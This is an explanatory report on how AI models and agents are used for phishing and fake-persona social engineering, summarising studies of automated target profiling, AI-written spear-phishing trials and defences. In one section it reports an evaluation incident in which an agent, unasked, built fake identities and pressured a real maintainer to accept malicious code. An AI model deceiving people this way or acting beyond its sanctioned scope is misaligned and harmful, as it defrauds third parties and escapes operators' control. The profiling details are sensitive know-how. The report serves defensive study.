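# AI agents in phishing and fake-persona social engineering: how the attacks work, what tests have found, and what defends against them

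## Phishing, fake personas and AI agents: the basics

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive electronic message to get the recipient to reveal a secret, open a harmful link or file, or approve something. It is a form of social engineering, which relies on deceiving or pressuring people into harmful actions rather than on breaking technical barriers. Phishing dates from the mid-1990s, when fraudsters posing as AOL staff asked the internet provider's customers for their passwords. For most of the time since, an attacker could send a crude message to millions of people or a careful one to a few, because careful messages took skilled work. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that work, and AI agents can do several steps of it in a row with little human help.

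### Deceptive messages and invented people

Social engineering doesn't require a computer. A stranger can use it to get into an office by carrying a large parcel and asking an employee to hold the door. The glossary entry *social engineering* by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several official definitions. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. A wider one also covers winning a person's trust to gain unauthorised access or commit fraud. The wider one is more useful for AI-run attacks because some of them don't ask for information. For example, an attacker might persuade a software developer to approve bad code.

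A common example of phishing is a text message about an undelivered parcel, with a link to a page that asks for card details. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its entry *Phishing* (2020) describes all phishing as "electronically delivered social engineering". That entry covers only messages meant to give the attacker access to the victim's system, typically by running malicious code there. A separate MITRE entry, *Phishing for Information*, covers messages meant to collect passwords or other data. People don't usually make this distinction. The definitions under NIST's *phishing* entry nearly all concern the theft of information.

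Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person with facts about that person. For example, the treasurer of a school fair might get an email that names the caterer the school has booked and gives a new bank account for the deposit. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of personalisation. A mildly personalised email urges people to update a program, though the sender doesn't know whether they use it. A semi-personalised email draws on where the recipient works or studies, and in what field. A "hyper-personalized" email draws on the recipient's latest projects, particular interests and collaborators.

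A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a history and accounts, that an attacker presents as a real person. A familiar example is a dating profile with a stranger's photographs and a made-up job abroad. According to MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2020), building a persona can involve profile details, photos, a network of contacts, plausible affiliations, and accounts on several sites, including the code-hosting site GitHub. Attackers do this so that a suspicious target who looks the person up will find something. The hacking group APT17 wrote biographies for its profiles on a Microsoft technical forum and posted in discussion threads there. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) describes how two other groups, Kimsuky and APT42, have posed as journalists and researchers to win the trust of academics, policy experts and politicians before stealing their passwords or sending them malware.

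A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone runs and presents as an independent person. A restaurant owner who praises the restaurant under three other names has three sockpuppets. A lone persona has to be believable as an individual, but sockpuppets can have little detail because they persuade by looking like strangers who agree. Attackers can combine the two by having one detailed persona make a request and several sockpuppets support it.

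### What makes an AI agent different from a chatbot

When someone asks a chatbot to write an email, it returns text. The person still has to send the email, read the reply and decide what to do next.

The programmer Simon Willison long avoided the word "agent" because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It then produces a request to use one of them, such as a search for a name. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model uses those results to produce its next request, and the loop continues until the model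 reaches the goal, stops without reaching it or hits a limit set by the operator.

The same model can run in a chatbot or an agent, so the difference lies mostly in the surrounding software and in how much a person checks. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US, stresses that agentic systems plan, decide and act without human intervention. The degree of autonomy varies, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews several scales of autonomy, including one that runs from AI as a tool, where a human fully controls the task, to fully autonomous AI, and observes that most of what people call agents falls short of full autonomy.

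### The stages of a targeted attack

A targeted attack usually passes through six stages. The right-hand column gives a rough idea of the human work each stage took before language models.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Human work before language models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Picks someone who controls money, access or a decision | Some judgement, little time |
| Reconnaissance | Collects public facts about the target's work, contacts and interests | Skilled and slow, with a risk of profiling the wrong person |
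| Building an identity | Sets up a name, a history and accounts that the target can look up | Slow, with upkeep over weeks or months |
| First contact | Sends a message that gives a believable reason to respond | Skilled writing in the target's language; sending was always cheap |
| Conversation | Answers questions, builds trust, deals with doubts | Heavy: a person's attention for as long as the exchange lasts |
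| Harmful request | Asks for the password, payment, download or approval | Short, but dependent on timing |

Many attacks skip some of these steps. The parcel text combines first contact and the harmful request in one message, with no reconnaissance or conversation, which is why it was cheap to run long before AI.

Other papers divide the sequence differently. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) uses four stages: investigation, planning, contact and execution. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), by Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses six, including evading detection and scaling up to more victims. Those two stages apply to a whole criminal operation rather than to the deception of one person. *Social-HUMINT* points out that the "kill chain", a standard model of network intrusions, puts all profiling of the target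 into a single early step. That matters little for malware, but in social engineering it hides much of the work that an AI agent can take over.

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves preparing phishing emails by hand for four targets. On average, they spent 23 minutes and 27 seconds researching each person and 10 minutes and 10 seconds writing the email, about 34 minutes in all. When an AI tool did both jobs and a person corrected the results, the human time fell to 2 minutes and 41 seconds. Without human checking, the only running cost was about four cents per email in fees to AI companies. Four targets is a very small sample, and the models date from 2024. The study also timed only the research and first email, not the work of maintaining a false identity or a conversation over several weeks, which would take a fraudster far longer than half an hour by hand.

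### Four degrees of automation

News reports tend to use "AI phishing" for at least four different situations, from a criminal using a chatbot to fix some grammar to software running the whole attack.

In the simplest AI-assisted attacks, the AI only drafts the messages. A human attacker chooses the target, asks a chatbot for, for example, a polite email in good German, sends it and handles the replies. The chatbot helps the attacker write better and faster. *Beyond Data Privacy* notes that clumsy grammar used to give phishing emails away, and any attacker can now avoid that by using a chatbot.

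An agent can also run the attack with a human in the loop, where a person checks or corrects its work before it takes effect. Heiding and colleagues set up one group of emails this way. The person corrected the research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, usually by changing one or a few words. Reviewing an email took about a minute even when it needed no changes. This makes the human the slowest and most expensive part of the process, so an attacker has a reason to do without one.

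An agent can also run the attack alone, on instruction. In another group of the same experiment, the tool researched the recipients, wrote the emails and sent them with no human input along the way. However, the researchers had recruited the recipients, who had stated their university and field when they signed up, and people had written the detailed instructions that the model followed. The emails also asked only for a click, so the agent never had to keep up a conversation.

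Mai and colleagues grade a model's help to criminals on a scale that follows much the same progression. Grade 3 is a draft that needs more work, grade 4 is material ready for use, grade 5 is a tool that carries out tasks under human oversight, and grade 6 is one that needs minimal human direction. Very few of the responses they collected from fourteen models reached grade 5. But they tested text exchanges, so their result concerns what a model will provide to a criminal who asks, and is weak evidence about what an agent with a browser and an email account can do.

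That scale leaves out one further degree, in which an agent deceives people without being asked to. This happened in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent that had been given a cybersecurity challenge to solve created fake identities and used them to press a real software developer to accept malicious code, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. AISI calls such behaviour "unsanctioned", meaning outside the scope that the operators intended.

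An agent that deceives unasked may work no more independently than one that deceives on instruction, but the deception has a different source. When a criminal uses a chatbot, supervises an agent or sends one off alone, a person wants the deception, and the problem is misuse. If an agent deceives unasked, the problem is a failure of the model's conduct, even if its operators made the failure easier, as AISI accepts that its own test design did to some extent. A filter that looks for criminal requests from users can stop some misuse, but it can't catch deception that follows a legitimate request, so someone has to watch what the agent does. The person who receives the message may be unable to tell whether anyone asked the agent to deceive them.

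### Four terms from software development

The UK case involved open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose to change. Four open-source terms come up repeatedly.

A maintainer decides which changes enter an open-source project. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they routinely deal with strangers.

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer accepts or refuses. On a public project, other users can comment on the request, so an attacker can use sockpuppets to pressure the maintainer.

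A supply-chain attack harms users by corrupting software they already trust and install. An attacker who gets one malicious change into a popular program can reach everyone who installs its next version, without deceiving any of them directly.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or a code file, to make the system act for the attacker. It resembles phishing aimed at a machine. One possible target is a developer's AI coding assistant.

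### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a message. It is popular because clicks are easy to record and harmless in an experiment. Heiding and colleagues gave each participant a separate link, logged who opened it and then showed that person a survey. Their experiment therefore did not measure how many people would have lost anything in a real attack.

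A click on a phishing link usually leads to a loss only after several more steps. The recipient has to stay on the page, miss the odd address and type in a password. The password has to work, and any second login check has to fail to stop the attacker. The loss rate is the product of the rates at each step. As a hypothetical example, if an attacker sends 1,000 messages, 10% of recipients click the link, 30% of those enter a password, and half of those passwords open an account, the attacker gets 100 clicks and 15 accounts. However, a malicious page can sometimes exploit a browser flaw and infect a computer as soon as it loads.

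Click-through rates can understate how many readers fall for a phishing email, because some recipients never open it. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, only 60 of 101 participants showed any activity, and the researchers suggest that the true rates among people who read their email might be higher. That is plausible, but dividing the clicks by 60 would overstate the rate, because they counted everyone who clicked as active, while a person who read the email, ignored it and never claimed the study's gift card counted as inactive. Security software can also inflate click-through rates. MITRE describes systems that open links automatically to check for malicious sites, and an experimenter who doesn't filter out these visits could count them as human clicks.

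A stricter measure is the share of recipients who enter a secret, such as a password, on the page behind the link. The strictest of the three is whether the target carries out the harmful request, such as making a payment, running a file or approving a change. Only this last measure suits every kind of social engineering, because a long conversation with a fake persona may contain no link. By this measure, an attack on a software project succeeds if the maintainer accepts the pull request, which the maintainer in the UK case refused to do.

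Defenders also count how many recipients report a message. One early report can let an organisation delete the same email from other inboxes and warn staff, so a campaign with a high click-through rate may still do little damage if somebody reports it within minutes. If few people open an email and nobody reports it, attackers can keep using it for a long time.

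## How an agent researches a target and writes the message

To send a tailored message, an agent has to build a profile of the right person from public information, then use part of that profile to write something the person will believe. Several research groups have tested these two stages and counted the mistakes. Their systems were very good at collecting and combining public facts but much worse at working out who those facts were about.

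### What goes in and what the agent infers

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. The agent searched the web, read the most promising pages, recorded facts about the person and used those facts to choose its next searches. The researchers ran it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and human reviewers checked every fact it recorded.

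Some of the facts an agent collects, such as an email address, are stated on a page. It can infer others from a single text. For example, someone who complains about a type of road junction found in Melbourne probably lives there. Other facts emerge only when the agent combines several sources. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work, from a second city at weekends and from expensive restaurants in both. From these posts, the system worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket, and the volunteer confirmed that it was right.

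Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system recorded about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct and about seven were wrong. It took 21 minutes and cost less than $3. Human experts took 18 minutes and found only about 15 facts, but all of them were correct. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system made about 21 errors per profile, but it did better in a second test, where 30 volunteers from varied occupations checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. Academics leave an unusually large public record, so the first test in particular shows what is possible when a lot of information about the target is public. Without web search, the models got almost nothing right, so the facts came from live pages and not from the models' training.

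In the second test in *Social-HUMINT*, the system read the LinkedIn and Facebook profiles of 14 participants, at a cost of 14 to 18 cents each. About 98% of the items it extracted were correct. Participants rated its guesses about their interests, skills and communication style 4.73 out of 5 on average, but this may overstate the system's accuracy because people readily accept general descriptions of themselves. Predicting which of four personalised approaches each participant would prefer was harder. The system picked the right one about 52% of the time, against 25% by chance. It was better at predicting the tone and language people would respond to than the interests that would attract them.

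Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a system by Kim and colleagues collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy but phone numbers with 71.4%.

### Finding the right person

A name and an affiliation largely identify a target, but the system in Maroni's *Artificial Scams*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, started with only an email address. The thesis tests each of the system's five components separately. The first guesses the owner's name, the second looks for social media profiles, the third chooses between the candidate names, the fourth selects a topic, and the fifth writes the email. All of them ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model.

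The name-guessing component included the right name in its list of candidates for 91% of 2,000 staff addresses from Enron, a US energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. Company addresses usually follow a pattern that reveals the person's name. The rate was 47% for addresses from outside Enron, which often contained initials or nicknames, and 56% for 152 addresses from personal websites.

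Finding the person's social media profiles was harder still, and the results differed greatly between platforms.

| Platform | Found the right profile | Correctly found none | Missed a listed profile | Chose the wrong profile | Gave a profile where none was listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 57% | 8% | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Instagram | 35% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 12% |
| X | 34% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
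| Facebook | 12% | 33% | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The percentages are rounded. The last column may overstate the errors, because Maroni took the correct answers mainly from people's own websites, and someone can have a Facebook account without linking to it there. Picking a stranger's profile (fourth column) is worse for an attacker than missing a profile (third column), because the email then describes the wrong person instead of just being vague.

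The component that chose between names was right in 51% of cases, or 77 addresses. Most of the errors arose earlier, because the right name was on the list for only 85 addresses. When it was on the list, the system chose it about nine times in ten.

Wrong profiles then led to wrong topics. Maroni judged 85.5% of the chosen topics relevant to the profiles the system had found, but only 50.5% relevant to the target's real profiles. Even so, 93.5% of the emails were well written.

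### How errors multiply

As with the steps from a click to a loss, the success rates of these stages multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system identifies the right person for 90% of addresses. It builds an accurate profile for 88% of those people, the rate that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, report for their own tool. It then writes a fitting message for 90% of the accurate profiles. Out of 1,000 addresses, 900 lead to the right person, 792 to an accurate profile and about 713 to a fitting message:

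0.9 × 0.88 × 0.9 ≈ 0.71

No stage fails more than 12% of the time, yet the whole chain fails for 29% of targets. Adding a fourth stage with a 90% success rate would lower the overall success rate from 71% to 64%. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on the cases that got through the previous stage. A component that scores 90% on clean test data may do much worse when its input contains another component's mistakes.

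The same arithmetic helps explain the Milan results. If a topic from the wrong profile never suits the real target, the drop from 85.5% to 50.5% implies that the system had usable information about the right person in about 59% of cases, and a better writing model would hardly change that share.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who emails thousands of people at a few cents each can tolerate wasting a third of the emails, but someone who needs one particular accountant to approve a payment cannot make up for a failure by emailing other people. An attacker can also have the system skip doubtful cases, which improves accuracy but reduces the number of targets.

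### From social media posts to emails

*PiMRef* (2025) reports that models given a person's raw profile tend to write generic text with only a weak connection to that person. The paper introduces a set of 14,672 test emails based on 681 researchers' public profiles.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write 17,916 phishing emails based on ordinary social media posts. They collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts, with at most 20 per person. Each email combined a type of deception, such as impersonation or a tempting offer, with a type of personal context, such as a location, a relationship or a recent event. The researchers sent none of the emails to the account holders. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

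Most new information about a person came from their first three to five posts, and by the tenth, another post added very little. The emails typically included only one or two real details, such as a hobby or a recent trip. A person's posts contained an average of eight or nine distinct names of people, places, organisations and the like, while an email contained between 17 and 50, most of them made up by the model.

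Three language models scored each email on eight yes-or-no criteria, including whether it was persuasive, whether the sender was credible and whether the content matched the person's posts. The majority decided, and no model scored its own emails. As a check, two people scored 150 emails, and the models agreed with them on about 98% of the individual scores. Depending on which model wrote them, 87% to 98% of the emails matched the posts and 57% to 88% had a credible sender.

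The researchers compared these AI-written emails with 3,937 real ones that language models had classified as spear phishing, out of a larger sample reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Between 75% and 92% of the AI-written emails counted as personalised, against 8.6% of the real ones. But the researchers had defined spear phishing as personalised, so most of the real emails must have been ordinary phishing. The real emails were also probably worse than average, because somebody had already recognised and reported them.

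Seventy people were then surveyed on how suspicious five emails seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw two harmless emails and three phishing emails. One group's phishing emails were written by AI, and the other group's were real phishing emails. The AI-written emails scored 2.75 on average and the real phishing emails 4.44. The group that saw the AI-written emails rated the harmless ones slightly more suspicious than the phishing, at 3.11 on average.

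That result is weaker than it sounds. The harmless emails came from the Enron archive, and a stranger's office correspondence from more than twenty years ago can easily look odd. Participants saw screenshots without links or personal identifiers, which removed some of the clues people use to spot phishing. The emails also weren't about the participants, so they couldn't tell when the model had invented a detail, such as the hotel on a trip, that the person who took the trip would recognize as false. The survey therefore measures how plausible the emails look to an outsider. It also covers only the emails and not the websites they link to, which *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) says earlier studies have largely ignored.

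### What gives these messages away

Confusing two people with the same name does the most damage, because every later detail is then wrong too. Stale facts are harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues note that web archives and copied pages keep information available long after the original has changed. An agent might therefore congratulate someone on a job they left two years ago. The Instagram posts in the social media study covered a whole year, but a birthday email based on one of them would be believable for only a few days.

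Models also invent details even when the facts they are given are correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to describe their own jobs, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write phishing emails from the answers, and showed each worker the results. One participant received an email about lesson plans but doesn't write any. Another read about an events coordination team that their workplace doesn't have. Targets can easily spot such errors, which almost anyone else would miss.

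Too much personal detail might also alarm people, although there is less evidence for this. Participants in that survey distrusted messages that were too friendly or flattering, and some said that a personal invitation would normally reach them by phone or text. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 7,700 people, in which those with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personalised email. But the model made poorer use of long profiles, so the result doesn't show that recipients found the emails intrusive.

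### Does personal detail do the persuading?

A fluent email about a plausible occasion, such as a change to the staff rota, might work as well as one that uses personal facts about the target, even though it takes no research.

The survey by Francia and colleagues gives some support to both views. It tested emails with four levels of information. The lowest level included only the employer's name. The second added the recipient's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest added a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. The rate at the two middle levels was about 36%, which was not clearly different from the lowest. Emails with only the employer's name therefore had about three quarters of the rate of the most detailed ones. Participants knew the phishing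 was simulated, so these percentages can't predict real clicks, but the comparison between levels is still informative.

Maroni also sent emails to students. Eight of the 28 who received a personalised email clicked on it, compared with one of the 27 who received a generic one. But the groups differed in other ways too. The first group had volunteered through cybersecurity and machine learning courses and knew a message might come. The second group received their email about three weeks later as part of a routine awareness programme.

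Comparisons within the personalised group are more useful, because the same system wrote all of those emails. According to Maroni, seven of the 14 students whose email had a relevant topic clicked, against one of the 14 whose topic was irrelevant or generic. If the topic made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the relevant topics would happen by chance less than one time in fifty. However, students with open social media profiles were more likely to get a relevant topic, and they may also click more. The evidence that names matter is weaker. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked, but with only eight clicks in the group, that would happen about one time in six even if names made no difference.

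Fluent writing alone doesn't explain these results, because the emails with irrelevant topics were generally well written too and did little better than the generic one. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, click-through rates were 3.7% for generic emails written by a model, 4.1% for generic emails written by people, and 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, although most recipients of the generic emails had no public profile.

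The two explanations overlap. A message's success seems to depend on whether its pretext fits the recipient's life, and researching the target is one way to find a pretext that does. Adding a job title to a request that doesn't fit does little. A fraudster who knows that every teacher at a school is filing reports this week may not need to research any of them individually. None of these studies varied fluency, pretext and personal detail independently, so they can't show how much each contributes.

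### What defenders can see and withhold

Targets usually can't tell that an agent is researching them, because nobody gets a notification when software reads their university web page. Social media companies can look for automated behaviour, limit the number of requests and ban accounts. For everyone else, withholding information is more practical than trying to detect its collection.

Making an account private is a simple way to keep its posts from an agent. About 30% of the Instagram profiles in Maroni's component tests were private, and the system could not reach their posts. *Social-HUMINT* notes that Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, except for TikTok users under 16. Deleting old posts from a public account probably helps less, because a model can get nearly everything it needs from ten posts.

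People can also make their accounts harder to connect, for example by using different usernames and removing links between a professional page and a personal profile. Connecting accounts was the step at which the Milan system failed most often. These measures also make it harder for people to find freelancers, researchers and others who want to be found.

Much of the information is outside the person's control. Chen and colleagues found that university and academic websites were among the main sources of facts about the people they profiled. Of 49 PDF files their system collected, 15 exposed details such as the author's name in hidden data. The researchers suggest that publishers remove such data from documents and photographs, avoid linking profiles automatically and leave out full names where an announcement doesn't need them. Some volunteers used their profiles as evidence to persuade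 publishers to delete the original pages and copies of them. Planting prompt injections or false data in a personal page almost never worked as a defence.

For employers, the most sensitive information may be who works with whom on which current project. The survey of US workers found the clearest increase when the emails mentioned both a colleague and a shared project, though it couldn't separate the effects of the two. An organisation could keep these details off its public team pages and give outsiders a shared mailbox to write to. Staff addresses that contain full names are convenient, but they also let an agent identify the person it is targeting, which is its first task.

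The writing stage leaves even fewer traces. If the attacker uses a company's online model, that company may be able to detect the requests, but no outside company can monitor a model running on the attacker's own computer. The recipient sees only the finished message, and a wrong name or an odd request may be the only warning. Two of the students in Milan replied to point out mistakes, one about the name and the other about a supposed interest. In a real attack, a reply like that would confirm that somebody reads email sent to that address, and it could give the attacker the correct information. Reporting the email would warn other people without helping the attacker.

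## Experiments that sent AI-written phishing to real people

Several research groups and companies have sent AI-written phishing emails to real recipients, with links to harmless pages, and counted the clicks. They did this because people's opinions of how plausible an email looks don't show what they would do if it arrived among their other mail. Click-through rates for the AI-written emails ranged from about 2% to more than 60%. Much of this variation comes from differences in who the recipients were and what they expected, so comparing different kinds of email within one trial is more useful than comparing rates between trials.

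### Early tests, in which people did better

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 112 people in four groups. One group received ordinary phishing emails from online databases, and a second received emails that GPT-4 had written. A third received emails that people had designed with the V-Triad, a set of rules that co-author Arun Vishwanath had published for making a deceptive message credible and relevant. The fourth received emails that GPT-4 had written from a prompt based on those rules.

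Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, a summary by the same researchers, gives click-through rates of 37% for GPT-4 alone, 74% for the human-designed emails and 62% for the combination. The paper gives ranges of 19–28% for the ordinary phishing, 30–44% for GPT-4, 69–79% for the human-designed emails and 43–81% for the combination. If the groups were about equal, each had only about 28 people. The gap between 37% and 74% is still too wide to be explained by chance, but the combination could have been as effective as the human-designed emails or clearly less effective.

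In 2023, IBM's X-Force Red, a team that customers hire to attack them, ran a test with a closer result. According to SecurityWeek, 14% of recipients clicked on the human-written email and 11% on the AI-written one.

### A trial with 101 volunteers

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues again compared phishing messages written by people and by AI, this time with a tool that researched each recipient before writing. The December 2024 preprint and the 2026 journal article describe the same 101 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence.

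The researchers recruited volunteers through campus flyers and university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. On the sign-up form, they asked for each person's university and field and said to expect targeted marketing emails, but didn't mention phishing or click tracking. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

The control group received a generic email about a research workshop, which the researchers adapted from spam in their own inboxes. The "human expert" group received an invitation to join a research project, which the researchers wrote themselves, following the V-Triad and a well-known list of persuasion techniques. Everyone in that group received the same text. In the fully automated group, GPT-4o did the research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a separate email for each person. The last group received emails from the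 same tool after two researchers had checked and corrected them.

The click-through rates were 12% for the generic email, 54% for the expert email, 54% for full automation and 56% for automation with a human in the loop. These correspond to 3 of 26 people, 13 of 24, 14 of 26 and 14 of 25. (One passage in the paper swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, but only this assignment fits the percentages.)

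With groups this small, the true rates could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values: if researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small groups, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share who clicked, n is the size of the group and z is 1.96. For the fully automated emails, p is 14/26 and n is 26, which gives a range of 35% to 71%. The range is 4% to 29% for the generic email, 35% to 72% for the expert email and 37% to 73% for the group with a human in the loop.

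### What "on par with experts" can mean

The researchers conclude that the automated emails performed "on par" with those of human experts. The observed rates were almost identical, but the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 26 percentage points in either direction. A trial would need about 390 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference, such as 54% against 44%. The researchers had planned for 100 to 125 people in total, which was enough to detect a large effect, and they found one when they compared the automated emails with the generic email. The automated emails did better by 42 points, with a plausible range of about 17 to 61.

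The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email for 24 people while the tool wrote a new one for each recipient. The study found that individually tailored AI emails did about as well as one good email written for a whole group. It did not test how well experts would have done with half an hour per person. The single email worked partly because everyone in the group was a student or researcher, and the research team doubts that it would work on a more mixed audience.

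The experts' 54% click rate may also be too high because of a formatting mistake. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link extended through the rest of the text, which may have attracted more clicks. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 whose email was formatted correctly (38%), though the difference may well be due to chance.

The gap between AI and people had closed since the GPT-4 study, both because the rate for AI alone rose from 37% to 54% and because the rate for human-designed emails fell from 74% to 54%. The two trials used different emails and different people, so neither change reliably measures progress. The researchers also graded the AI's writing and found that 71% of the emails needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. All their figures for 2023 are multiples of 25%, so they may be based on as few as four emails.

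Participants explained in their own words why they had or hadn't trusted the email. About 40% of the answers in both AI groups mentioned the personal content as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion. The tool profiled 88% of targets accurately, found the right person but little useful information for 8%, and profiled somebody else for 4%. That is far better than the Milan system did with only an email address, partly because the sign-up form gave the tool a name, a university and a field, which together rarely fit two people.

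### A university with 7,700 employees

Larger trials had already tested AI-written phishing, but with standard texts. Czybik and colleagues list three, with about 9,000 to 37,000 participants each. In the largest, by Weinz and colleagues, click-through rates exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies. In a university trial, Bethany and colleagues found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones when they seemed to come from inside the university.

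Czybik and colleagues tested individually tailored emails as part of compulsory phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They started with the addresses of 7,741 employees, including researchers, office staff, technicians and working students, and a web search found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Open models running on the team's own hardware profiled 3,310 of these people and wrote an email to each. A phishing researcher with access to the same information wrote to another 100 by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing per email. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password request written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

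Of the 3,177 AI-personalised emails delivered, 330 (10.4%) drew a click. The generic email written by GPT-4o drew 65 clicks from 1,735 deliveries (3.7%), and the generic one written by a human drew 79 from 1,918 (4.1%). The paper gives the personalised rate as 10.0% because it counts every email sent, including those that were not delivered.

The researchers overstate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate, because the groups differed in more than the email they received. Everyone who received a personalised email had left some public trace online, while most of those who received a generic one had not. Among people who received generic emails, those with a public trace were more likely to click, perhaps because more of them used their university account regularly.

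The trial included a fairer comparison. The researchers had picked 600 people with public information at random to receive the generic emails. Of the 547 who got them, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. Against that rate, personalisation multiplied the clicks by about 1.8:

(330/3,177) ÷ (32/547) ≈ 1.8

The 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, so personalisation almost certainly helped, but it probably didn't triple the rate.

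Nearly all the gain from personalisation came from people with a small or medium amount of public information. In those two groups, 12.7% and 12.1% clicked on a personalised email, compared with about 6% on a generic one. Among the third of people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on a personalised email and 5.5% on a generic one. This may be because the models used long profiles less well.

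The hand-written emails did much better than any of the others. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 clicked (24%, with an interval of 17% to 34%). The researcher who wrote them had the same information as the models, spent seven minutes per target, and got more than twice as many clicks. The researchers treat the 24% rate as an upper limit for what better models might achieve, but there is no obvious reason why those models couldn't beat emails that one person wrote in seven minutes each.

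### Why the large trial found 10% and the small one 54%

Part of the difference is unrelated to the quality of the AI. The generic email, which no tool had tailored to anyone, got 12% in the small trial and about 4% in the large one.

The volunteers and the Braunschweig employees had very different expectations. The volunteers had signed up for a study, told the researchers their field and agreed to receive emails based on it, so some of their clicks may reflect cooperation more than deception. The Braunschweig employees received a phishing warning a week before the first emails, along with training material and an instruction not to click on suspicious links even if they thought the message was part of the exercise. Two earlier exercises at the same university, in 2024, had click-through rates of 5.3% and 7.0%.

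The emails and their recipients also differed. Many of the small trial's volunteers were students, who have reason to open an offer of research work, while a university's workforce includes accountants and laboratory technicians. The small trial's tool started from a name, a university and a field, while the one in Braunschweig started from an email address. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote much better than the open models, the smallest of which had three billion parameters, a rough measure of size. The researchers in Braunschweig tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and found it produced better profiles than their own models.

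No one can say how much each factor contributed, because the trials changed all of them at once. Comparing how far each tool improved on a generic email is more informative. In the small trial, the automated emails got 4.7 times as many clicks per recipient as the generic one, but the control group had only three clicks, so the uncertainty interval is wide, from about 1.5 to 14. In the fair comparison in Braunschweig, the larger trial, the ratio was 1.8. This falls within the small trial's interval, so the two results are compatible, but the larger trial estimates the effect of personalisation much more precisely.

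### A training company's agent against its own experts

Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports a longer series of tests. Hoxhunt sells phishing training to companies and sends their employees simulated attacks. It compared AI-written emails with emails written by its red teams (specialists who imitate attackers). The table gives the click-through rates.

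| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human red teams | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI compared with humans | 31% lower | 10% lower | 24% higher |

Hoxhunt calls this a 55% improvement, adding the 31% and the 24%. But the AI's rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, while the red teams' rate fell by almost half. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the absolute rates across the whole period because the 2023 test used ChatGPT with a single prompt, while later rounds used an agent given information such as the recipient's role and country. The same caution should apply to the 55%, which is also based on results from both methods.

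The last two rounds are easier to compare. From one to the next, the agent's rate rose by about a third, while the red teams' rate barely changed. The agent sent 70,000 emails in each round, so chance can't explain its gain. In November 2024 it did better than the red teams against beginners and worse against people with more than six months of training. By March 2025 it did at least as well as the red teams against people at every level of experience.

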